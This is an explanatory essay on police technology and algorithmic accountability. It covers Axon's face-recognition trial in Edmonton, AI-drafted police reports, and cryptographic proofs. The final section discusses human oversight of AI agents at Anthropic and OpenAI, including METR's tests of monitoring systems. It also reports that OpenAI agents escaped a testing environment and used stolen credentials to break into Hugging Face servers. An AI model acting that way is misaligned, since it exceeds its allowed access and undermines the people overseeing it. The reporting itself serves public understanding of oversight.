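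Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras". The board distrusted claims of 99% accuracy because the figure depends on distance, lighting and whether the camera is moving. It preferred to ask how often the software matches the wrong person (a false positive) and how often it misses the right one (a false negative). A false match to a most-wanted list may lead an officer to approach an innocent person as if they were dangerous. The software also made more errors with women, young people and people of colour.

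The board's second condition was that no place should adopt face recognition without an open democratic process in which the public could object. Unlike the condition about accuracy, this one could not be met with better software.

Axon agreed on 27 June 2019 to keep face recognition off its products, as the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) announced. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, staffed Axon's ethics board, and its director, Barry Friedman, later chaired the board. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, accepted the board's advice but was more guarded. Tech.co's *Police Body Cam Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software* quotes him as saying that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", which left the company to decide how long the commitment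 would last.

### The drones and the resignations

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones. Police would use a drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small pilot. According to the Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways*, the majority considered Axon's proposed safeguards but believed that some US police agencies fail to enforce their own policies.

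On 2 June, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings and would install them, alongside surveillance cameras, in schools and other public places. The board had never considered this use. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as the board's operating principles required.

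Nine members resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) has nine signatures, though the Associated Press later counted eight resignations. The Policing Project's press release, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), gives the board thirteen members, while The Markup gives it twelve. The 8–4 vote accounts for only twelve members, which may explain The Markup's figure.

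Axon then halted the drone plan. The resignations achieved what the vote had not, because they brought bad publicity. Bovens's definition of accountability covers consequences such as bad publicity, but the members could use it only once, and they gave up their access to the company by resigning. The effect also faded. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots carrying "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought a Belgian drone maker. In September it told The Markup that it had no such product for sale.

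The board had been more effective earlier. The departing members credited it with keeping face recognition off the cameras and persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. They had stayed when Axon consulted them and rejected their advice, but left when it announced a far more sweeping plan without consulting them.

### The council that replaced the board

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The company calls the council independent, but The Markup reported that an Axon executive vice president led it. The Markup also found no public reports by the council and no copy of its operating principles. Axon has since published a year-end report for 2023.

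Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists eight American and seven British council members, including two men who have been in prison and a retired nurse whose son was killed by gun violence. In this respect the council is closer to the people whom police stop and arrest than the first board was, which counted "at least one member from affected communities" and admitted it was not diverse enough. But the council considers only a limited number of early-stage products each year, and none of the fifteen profiles mentions building or testing face recognition.

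In December 2025, Axon announced its return to face recognition. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, wrote that the company was proceeding "with insights from" the council. He did not say what the council had advised or whether it supported the trial. By contrast, the first board published its advice in a 2019 report, so anyone could compare that advice with what the company did.

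### Fifty cameras in Edmonton

Axon ran the trial with the city police in Edmonton, Alberta. Canada's federal directive does not apply to them. The force already had software that helps investigators search its mugshots. With the new cameras, it would check the faces of people who happened to be near an officer against a list of people it considered dangerous.

From 3 December 2025, up to 50 officers wore the cameras on normal shifts, but only in daylight. According to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), the software ran automatically whenever a camera was actively recording. Officers switch to active recording when they start an investigation or respond to a call. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reports that the system compared the faces of everyone within 13 feet (about four metres)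 with the mugshots of people on the list. It also reports that images without a match were to be deleted.

The cameras ran in what the police called "Silent Mode", so the officers wearing them got no alerts. Specially trained officers checked the possible matches later. The police planned to delete the still images after the trial and keep the original video under their usual rules.

News reports gave the size of the watch list as either 6,341 or about 7,000. The smaller figure counts people with a "flag or caution" on their record, for example as violent, armed or likely to escape. A separate list had 724 people with at least one warrant for a serious crime. The two lists have 7,065 entries in total, or slightly fewer people if anybody was on both. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) refers to about 7,000 "high-risk offenders", but high-risk offenders were only one of the categories. The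 figure counts the people the software was looking for, not the people whose faces it scanned.

Axon had declined to name the company that supplied the face-matching software. In April 2026, CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* identified it as Corsight AI, an Israeli company whose technology has reportedly been used for mass surveillance in Gaza. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that Essex Police in England had paused their use of Corsight's software after an initial assessment warned of possible demographic bias. The British Standards Institution has given Corsight a mark of trust after an independent assessment. Edmonton residents could not consider any of this during the trial because they did not know who the supplier was.

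The documents also describe a "critical fault" that stopped the matching for a week. The police asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January, but it is unclear whether they were allowed to.

### A privacy assessment sent the day before

Alberta requires a privacy impact assessment for projects that collect highly sensitive personal information. Edmonton police announced the trial on 2 December and said they had submitted their assessment to Diane McLeod, the province's information and privacy commissioner. Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment* quotes the Edmonton Journal's report that the assessment reached McLeod's office that afternoon. The cameras went into use the next day.

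McLeod said the police needed her approval. She told CBC, "There is no exception in the act for pilots," according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police replied that section 7 of the privacy regulations requires the "submission" of an assessment and "does not specify a need to await feedback".

McLeod says that the law covers trials, and the police did not deny this, since they had submitted an assessment. The question is whether a force must wait after submitting one. If the police are quoting the regulation fairly, its wording favours them. But on their reading the assessment has little effect, because a force can submit it too late for anyone to suggest a change. The city government's own standard has the same gap. According to the City of Edmonton, its departments must give the commissioner an assessment before they start a project that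 uses innovative technology, which would allow a department to submit one only an afternoon ahead.

The force's history with the commissioner's office probably did not help. *Commissioner Comments on Edmonton Police Service's Use of Clearview AI's Facial Recognition* (2020), from Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner, records that the force had not been forthcoming about employees' use of Clearview AI, a face-search service. The commissioner at the time learned of it only after a data breach exposed Clearview's client list.

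McLeod warned in December that the trial might end before she finished her review, and it did. Her review was still under way in mid-April 2026, more than four months after the start of the trial, which was planned to last 29 days. The police had not yet published their report on the results either.

The Edmonton Police Commission, an appointed civilian body that oversees the force, had reviewed the plan in September 2025, according to its chair, Ben Henderson. He said the commission had no objections because the trial was only a proof of concept that would collect data for further assessment. He expected the police to report on the trial before taking any further action.

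Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues that the trial had no legal basis, which Henderson disputes. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she calls the trial probably the highest-risk algorithmic surveillance programme she has seen in Canada. The police's assessment accepted that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms limits the collection of biometric data, but argued that body cameras could lawfully use face recognition under strict controls, a question no court has settled.

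### Friedman's criticism and Axon's answer

Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. He wanted the company to publish its evidence that the technology had improved. He also said that neither the police nor a vendor should make this decision alone, and that local legislators should have deliberated first, which was the 2019 board's second condition.

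Smith replies that the trial was early-stage field research, "not a launch." He says face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, that oversight is clearer, and that a person will review every match. Axon also says it tunes the system to avoid naming the wrong person, even if it sometimes misses someone on the list. The company concedes that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people.

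His case for a field test is fairly strong. The first board had insisted that accuracy in a laboratory is a poor guide to accuracy with a moving camera on a dim street, so someone eventually has to try the software outdoors. But Axon could have done this without scanning the public. It could have recruited a few hundred volunteers of different ages and skin tones, put some of their photographs on a mock list and had officers walk past them. Because the researchers would have known exactly who was there, they could also have measured how many people on the list the software missed, which is very hard to do among strangers.

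Because the trial was called research, it can also be compared with the US rules for research on people, which normally require a review board to approve a study before it starts. In Edmonton, the police force, which hoped to use the product, and Axon, which hoped to sell it, chose the starting date.

### What checking a match can settle

The police and Axon emphasised that people would verify the matches. A reviewer compares the face from the camera with a mugshot and judges whether they show the same person. In Edmonton the reviewers could do this without a suspect standing in front of them, which was a safeguard against mistaken identity. Officers on patrol received no alerts, so none of them should have stopped anyone because of a match.

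An example with invented accuracy figures shows how little of the system this covers. Edmonton has more than a million people, so the 7,065 entries equal about 0.7% of its population. Suppose the cameras scan 10,000 people, 70 of whom are on the list, and the software recognises 90% of those 70 and wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the others.

| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
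| Matched, so a person checks | 63 | 10 | 73 |
| Not matched, so nobody checks | 7 | 9,920 | 9,927 |
| All people scanned | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

If the reviewers are perfect, they reject all 10 wrong matches, but they don't see the seven people the software missed and have no reason to think about the 9,920 others. The software has still measured the face of a neighbour who came to the door, or of the woman who called the police, and compared it with a list of suspected dangerous people. The reviewer can't undo that, and it isn't the reviewer's job to decide whether it should have happened.

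EFF (2025) warns that police with live face recognition could quickly identify people who merely come into an officer's view, including protesters, and link them to other personal information. The police reduce this danger by deleting images that match nobody. But this protection depends on the force keeping the list short and the deletion rule in place, and the people who review matches control neither.

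The reviewer also does not decide who belongs on the list. A flag comes from a previous encounter with the police, and a person can match his mugshot without deserving the flag. The first board thought reasonable people could disagree even about using mugshots. A mugshot database covers fewer people than a database of all licensed drivers, which limits the surveillance, but it also reproduces any unfairness in past arrests.

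Alberta made body cameras compulsory in 2023, saying they would document police encounters and help resolve complaints. In the Edmonton trial, officers could not record without also scanning faces. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* argued after Axon's 2019 decision that adding face recognition turns a tool for holding police to account into one for watching the public, however accurate the software is. The law professor Gideon Christian made the same objection to the Edmonton trial.

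Reviewers will also face harder conditions if the police adopt the system. The police hope it will eventually warn officers that a dangerous person is nearby, and Smith's post allows "trained officers in the field" to verify matches. An officer at a tense call has a few seconds to do so, and Green's evidence from London suggests that police are too ready to trust live matches. Axon promises stricter standards as the technology gets closer to real-time use. But the accuracy of reviewers working after the event would not show how well an officer on the street could verify matches.

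### Who could have stopped the trial

| Body | What it did | Power over the start of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Axon's advisory council | Gave Axon "insights" that Smith did not describe | None, since it only advises |
| Edmonton Police Commission | Reviewed the plan in September and did not object | Untested, because it did not object |
| Alberta's privacy commissioner | Received the assessment the day before | Disputed, and the police started anyway |
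| Elected legislators | Did not deliberate first, according to Friedman | Could pass a law forbidding the trial or setting conditions |

An advisory board is the easiest of these to set up and can get involved earliest. Axon's first board saw products that no regulator knew about, and in 2019 it got a result that would have taken most legislatures years. But the company could reverse that result without involving the members who had recommended it, most of whom had been gone for three and a half years by December 2025.

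A regulator doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, and it applies a law that the company did not write. But it can stop a trial beforehand only if the law makes the project wait. The simplest fix would be a clause barring a public body from beginning until the commissioner has responded or a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, has passed. The deadline would protect the police from a review that drags on, as this one did. Even then, the commissioner could only apply the privacy law, so she could find a scan lawful even if the city did not want it.

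An elected body can decide that question. The Associated Press reports that several US states and dozens of cities have tried to curtail police use of face recognition, and the EU prohibits live scanning in public except for serious crimes. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board in 2022, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

Elected bodies have weaknesses too. They are slow, and a majority may approve surveillance that falls mostly on other people. Smith cites a survey in which 74% of American adults thought face recognition could help solve crimes more quickly. In Edmonton, according to Pixel Envy, distrust of the police is much higher among Indigenous and homeless residents than in the city as a whole. The first board anticipated this problem with majorities and wanted courts to protect people who lose out in the political process.

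Ottawa's police have proceeded in a more cautious order. In June 2026 their police board approved the first phase of a face recognition project that will search booking photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026). That phase includes legal reviews, a privacy assessment and written policies. At the same meeting the board approved a plan for body cameras, which the force will buy from Axon with built-in AI features under a $27.2 million contract that runs until 2031. According to the force's list of risks for the cameras, they use no face recognition. If Axon offers the feature before 2031, the force could add it despite that statement, unless the board has already required another vote.

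## AI-drafted police reports and records that outsiders can check

Police officers also check the output of Draft One, an Axon product that writes the first version of a police report from the sound on a body camera recording. Prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges, and judges use them to decide whether to keep somebody in jail. Both need to know whether the words describe what the officer saw, and the officer's review can help them only if it leaves a record. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told a conference in 2026 that forces should be ready to prove how they created a report, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*

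### What Draft One keeps

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how officers use the tool to write reports. The officer picks a recording, selects the type of incident and can type or dictate extra details. A language model then writes a narrative of 200 to 800 words from the transcript, leaving bracketed gaps where information is missing. The officer edits the text and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and would testify to its accuracy.

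The review matters because the model does more than transcribe. In a medical example from *SB 524* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an AI note-taker described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, found that Draft One had invented an officer's presence at a crime scene, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*. They refuse reports that officers wrote with AI.

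Axon offers police forces some ways to make officers read AI-drafted reports. One setting inserts absurd sentences that the officer must delete, such as an alibi involving a time loop. An officer who finds them has at least skimmed the page, but might still miss a wrong name. The software blocks the report until the officer has deleted them all, so the force can't use them to measure how often officers catch errors, as it could with planted test cases.

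Another setting requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, which can be set from 10% to 40%. Police in Warren, Michigan, chose 10% for their trial, according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. Axon counts text that fills bracketed gaps toward the minimum. In a 400-word draft, an officer can therefore make the required 40 words of changes by filling eight gaps with five words each, without checking any sentence the model wrote.

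In July 2025 EFF published an investigation of Draft One that drew on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that the software did not save its first draft or the officer's edits. The draft disappeared once the officer had copied the text into a report and closed the window. The logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed.

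Some forces could not identify their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because each one contained a searchable disclosure. Axon kept a record of which reports used its tool, and exported it when a Colorado force needed to answer a records request.

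An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that the company did not store the original draft because it didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Axon told Belanger (2025, *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*) that Draft One mirrored existing practice, in which forces keep only the final approved report. It added that officers remained responsible for the content, that an unalterable audit trail recorded each use, and that forces could now export usage figures for each officer.

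A Draft One report combines the work of a company's software and an officer. Axon is right that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version, but the officer wrote all of those versions. Without the Draft One draft, a force can't tell how often its officers correct the software. Axon may be able to learn something about this, since Axon (2025) describes a process that summarises officers' edits, removes personal details and keeps the insights indefinitely.

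### California's rule on the first draft

California passed SB 524 in October 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 524*, police who use AI to write a report must say so in the report and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. For as long as the department keeps the report, it must also keep the first draft and a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on.

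An early version of the law would have required forces to keep every draft, according to LegiPlex, but the final version requires them to keep only the first. It doesn't require a record of the officer's edits. It also sets no penalty for a force that loses the draft, and no rule on whether a court should then disregard the report.

EFF had pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply. Axon responded by announcing a setting, planned for December 2025, that saves the original draft. The setting is off by default and available only in the United States. The Tsuut'ina Nation's police in Alberta also use Draft One, for lesser offences and with a supervisor's approval, according to Global News' *‘Need to do things differently’* (2026). Because the setting is not available in Canada, a defence lawyer there could not count on getting the first draft.

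Even a Californian force has to choose its settings carefully. One option deletes the draft when the force deletes the recording, and Axon warns forces not to use that option if they must keep reports longer than recordings.

### What a defence lawyer can learn from it

Suppose a driver denies drinking, and the police report states that his eyes were bloodshot. Draft One uses only audio, so it had no images of his eyes. The table shows what his lawyer could find out.

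| What the lawyer has | What she can learn |
|---|---|
| Final report and recording | Whether anybody mentioned his eyes aloud, and perhaps whether the video shows them |
| Also the audit trail | Who requested the draft, from which recording, and whether the officer added details first |
| Also the first draft | Whether the sentence was there before the officer started editing |
| Also the officer's added details and every edit | Whether the officer supplied the sentence, accepted it or rewrote it |

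If the sentence is missing from the first draft, the officer added it and cannot blame the software. If the sentence is in the first draft, but nobody mentioned his eyes on the recording and the officer added no details, the software must have made it up. The lawyer can then ask in court why the officer signed the report, and what else the officer failed to check. Without the first draft, the officer could say that the AI wrote the sentence, and the lawyer could not disprove it.

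Keeping the first draft would not always show courts which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote, although EFF wrote in December 2025 that it would let them see this readily. Draft One works the officer's typed or dictated details into the first draft and does not store them separately. If an officer typed "bloodshot eyes" before generating the draft, the phrase would look like the software's work in the saved version. The audit trail would show that the officer had added something, but not what. Storing those details, which are usually short, would solve this problem.

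SB 524 also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, so the driver's lawyer probably couldn't present it as an earlier account that the officer later contradicted. She could still use it to show what the officer had been asked to check.

### An Arizona judge without the draft

An Arizona court has already had to rule without such a record. In October 2026, a state trooper stopped a driver for allegedly driving over 100 miles an hour, and reported a smell of alcohol and bloodshot eyes. The report ended with a notice that Truleo, a rival of Draft One, had helped to generate it from the trooper's own account. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, Commissioner Daniel Fenzel, the judicial officer at the first hearing, did not have that account and could not tell which allegations the AI had written. He therefore found that he could not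 determine probable cause, and released the driver. Prosecutors later charged the driver.

A state police lawyer told Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, that troopers must check the draft against the camera footage and a supervisor must review it. The trooper may well have followed these rules, but, as with Uber's protocols, a rule that staff must check does not show a court that they did.

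Later in November, Fenzel found probable cause for some charges in a case where Gilbert police had used Draft One, but gave the report limited weight for the same reason. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, Gilbert police knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised the issue. It is too early to say whether courts in general will insist on better records.

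The county's prosecutors drafted a longer disclosure in which the officer states that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that the officer provided all the facts. That wording might suit an officer who pastes finished notes into a chatbot, but Draft One writes the narrative from a recording. Attaching the first draft would answer Fenzel's question better than a longer assurance from the officer.

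### Sealing a rule in advance

A first draft can help a court judge one report, but the shift worker who lost her housing allowance cannot check whether the city applied the same rule to everybody, because she sees only her own file. The city could publish all the files, but that would expose thousands of people's incomes.

*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and six other computer scientists and lawyers, proposes that agencies prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they fixed a rule before knowing whom it would affect, applied it to everyone, and can reproduce each result. The article argues that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Readers may not be able to predict how the code will behave, and they can't tell whether the agency ran it.

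The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The city puts the text of its rule and a long secret random number through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters:

seal = H(rule, secret number)

The city publishes the seal and keeps the rule and the number secret. Changing even a comma of the rule produces a different seal, and nobody can feasibly find another rule that produces the same one. When a court later orders the city to reveal the rule and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the seals match. The secret number stops outsiders from trying likely rules, such as income limits of 1,400, 1,500 and 1,600, until one matches.

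The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling her which is red. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would guess right only half the time, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers she can be confident that the colours differ, but she doesn't know which ball is red.

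Proofs about software use algebra instead of a game. The city turns its rule into equations that all hold only if each step of the calculation is correct. The proof shows that the city has numbers that satisfy the equations, without disclosing those numbers.

### The housing allowance, with proofs

In the housing example, the city could use both tools as follows:

1. In January the council adopts its rule, which is to pay anyone whose average income over three months is 1,500 or less. The city publishes a seal of the rule.
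2. The shift worker applies. The city seals her monthly incomes of 1,300, 1,300 and 2,200, adds that seal to a public list and gives her the secret number for it, so that she can check that the sealed figures are hers.
3. The software calculates an average of 1,600, and the city refuses her application.
4. The city publishes a proof that the sealed rule, applied to the data under her seal, gives "refuse". It does the same for every other applicant on the list.

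Anyone can check the proofs without seeing anyone's income. If an official tried to pay a friend whose sealed income averaged 1,700, the city could not produce a valid proof of that result. Nor could it produce one for a result that changed because the city quietly switched to a six-month average in March.

The proofs therefore show that the rule the city sealed in January produced every result on the list, but not that the rule is lawful or fair. A city could seal a rule that refuses everyone with a foreign passport and still prove that it applied the rule correctly.

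The proofs also don't establish that the data are true. In Allegheny County, a database fault turned some families' earlier reports into zeros, and a proof would have confirmed that the model had calculated correctly from those zeros. The shift worker can check her own figures, but a parent who never sees the risk score's inputs can't check them. The list also has to be complete. If the city loses an application, only the person who sent it is likely to notice that their seal is missing.

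Whether proofs expose a coding error depends on what the agency seals. In Arkansas, the software vendor coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. If the state had sealed the correct flowchart, the vendor could not have produced valid proofs for the people whose hours came out wrong. Sealing the vendor's code instead would have made every proof valid, and those people would still have lost their care.

Human review is hard to fit into this scheme. The city could make the clerk's decision an input, so that a refusal has a valid proof only if he clicked "accept". The proof would show that somebody with his login clicked, but not that he read the file. If the rule also lets him change "refuse" to "pay" whenever he sees fit, a valid proof is possible for either result. The more discretion the rule gives the clerk, the less a proof can establish about how the city treats people.

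Draft One could use the first tool without the second. A police force could seal each draft, the officer's added details and each edit as they were made, and send only the seals to the court. The drafts would stay private until a judge asked for them, and the court could then use the seals to check whether anybody had altered them. Axon says its audit trail cannot be altered, but a defence lawyer cannot check that independently.

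### What the authors leave to legislatures and courts

Kroll and colleagues do not expect cryptography to settle what the rule should be. They observe that statutes are often vague, sometimes because legislators could not agree, and that agencies and courts usually work out the details later. Software can't run on a vague rule, so a programmer ends up choosing the details, as the engineer may have done with the three-month average. Kroll and colleagues want lawmakers and the public to take part in these choices, and engineers to design systems that officials and courts can review afterwards.

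They also see a use for secrecy that still allows review. A tax authority may want to hide how it chooses whom to audit, because publishing the method would help people evade tax. It could seal the method, prove to the public that it applied the method consistently, and show the contents only to a judge. That is reasonable for tax audits but would not be enough for the shift worker. A proof would assure her that the city had treated her like everybody else, but she could not argue against the three-month average without knowing about it.

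Some fairness requirements can go into the sealed rule too, and the agency can then prove that it met them, but somebody has to choose the requirements first. Amsterdam's officials chose an equal share of wrong flags, and another definition of fairness would have produced a different model.

### What the proofs cost

A proof about the three-month average covers a few additions, a division and a comparison, so an ordinary computer could produce it almost instantly. Modern AI models perform billions of calculations or more for each output, and proving each calculation takes far more computation than doing it.

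Researchers have quickly reduced the computing time these proofs need. In *zkGPT*, a 2025 paper, Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported proving a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. A year earlier, in *zkLLM*, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported proving a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Their proof was under 200 kilobytes and took only seconds to check, so the organisation producing the proof does most of the computing.

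At 15 minutes each, proofs for Palm Beach County's 3,000 reports would take 750 hours. One machine could finish them in about a month, and the county took four months to produce the reports. However, Draft One uses a variant of ChatGPT, which is probably much larger than that model. The proofs would also be an odd use of money, because they would show that a particular model produced a particular draft from a particular recording, even if the draft wrongly put an absent officer at the scene. Saving the draft is much cheaper and more useful to a defence lawyer.

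The case is stronger where an agency has reason to keep its model secret and people have reason to suspect special treatment. A score based on a few dozen facts about a person takes little calculation, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Legal conditions inside AI agents

The city in the example proves afterwards that it followed its rule. Some researchers want software to check legal conditions before it acts, particularly for AI agents, which choose and take actions without a person approving each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every agent and tying it to an identified person or company that answers for it. A contract or other legal instrument that software can evaluate would set the agent's authority. The system would check each act against that instrument and the law in force at the time, and that person or company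 could withdraw the agent's authority.

If the city used an agent to process housing applications, one clause might forbid it to refuse anyone without a clerk's approval. The agent could draft the refusal letter, but the check would stop it from sending the letter until a clerk approved it. The system would record the attempt and the outcome.

The city could build such a check itself. But Blycha and colleagues argue that controls written by the organisation alone may set what an agent can access without establishing whose legal authority it acts under, so their registry would be independent. This could help a court work out which of several companies is responsible for an agent's actions, but it would not improve the city's clause.

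Software can check whether a clerk has approved a refusal or whether a payment exceeds a limit, but it can't easily check whether the clerk's involvement was meaningful. If a city's software counted any approval as meeting the legal test, it would repeat the mistake that the Amsterdam appeal court found in Uber's case.

There is little evidence yet about how well any of this works. Blycha and colleagues list formal analysis of possible attacks and practical testing among their open questions. More broadly, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effects. The studies often called for human oversight without stating who should review, on what evidence and with what power to overrule.

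If a judge struck down the three-month average, the city could search even an imperfect record of these checks for every refusal that relied on it and reopen those cases without waiting for appeals.

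## Human checks on AI agents inside companies, and outside evaluators

The companies that build AI agents can't have a person approve everything their agents do, as a clerk could approve every refusal letter that a housing agent drafts, because the agents do too much. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at once on the busiest internal platform at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made that month, which would take one person more than 31 years to check at one second each.

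### What people still check

Companies therefore save people's attention for the actions that could do the most damage. An agent might edit a test file freely but need a person's approval, a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, before deleting a database. Companies can also limit what an agent can access. The guide to agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has ten principles, of which the first is "least privilege" and the tenth is human oversight. Least privilege means giving an agent no more access than its task needs.

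At Anthropic, an automated monitor examines every action on that platform before it takes effect. In August it blocked about 21,000 decisions, or roughly one in 47,000. A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in every 1,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers, who should have time to read them properly. But the reviewers see only what the software sends them, so a small number of cases could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss problems.

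METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published results from testing the monitors at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, took part in the second test. Each test took three weeks and revealed several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. The method resembles planting wrong recommendations among a clerk's files to see whether the clerk notices them.

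Engineers also check the code that agents write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributed about eight times as many lines a day as before. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but it is a fair measure of how much code there is to read. With eight times as much to read, an engineer who went from spending a quarter of the day reading code to spending all of it would have half as long for each line.

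When these checks fail, the company investigates and usually decides what to tell others. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped a testing environment. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Anthropic disclosed a failure of its own in its August risk report. An outsider could hardly have discovered this lapse, which is described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

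### Who can hold back a release

Before a company releases a model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities and senior people decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and executives decide. In spring 2025, a spokesperson told the news site Obsolete that the company had consolidated all safety governance under the group, whose leaders serve one-year terms (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

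OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the non-profit foundation that controls the company, has more power. Delaware's attorney general obtained commitments about the committee when OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI can still release a model unless the committee intervenes, whereas a research ethics board must approve a study before it starts.

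Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the company's directors, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees therefore influence any particular model indirectly, through the directors they choose. They may also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not done so for the August 2026 report.

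Both bodies can ask managers questions, and OpenAI's can impose a consequence, so they come close to what Bovens calls a forum. But they are part of the companies they judge, and they mostly work from what managers tell them. Their deliberations are also private, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's committee has never stopped a model because every model was safe enough, or has quietly delayed several.

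### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators are supposed to reduce this dependence on managers. The most detailed example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI.

Faster AI development leaves less time for human checks. Suppose a safety team needs three months to evaluate a new model, and the company used to take a year to make a substantial improvement. The team had nine months between evaluations. If the same improvement now takes six months, the team has only three.

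Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of its access to Anthropic. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and records of what agents had contributed to research. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that excluded particularly sensitive matters. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the acceleration of AI R&D met METR frequently and gave feedback on its analysis. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

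METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which since October 2025 had grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

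The estimate has weak points, most of which METR lists itself. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may miss slower progress on vaguer work. Anthropic's early growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more dramatic. METR found no bottleneck likely to halt the acceleration within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. The researchers also disagreed among themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

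### What Anthropic removed

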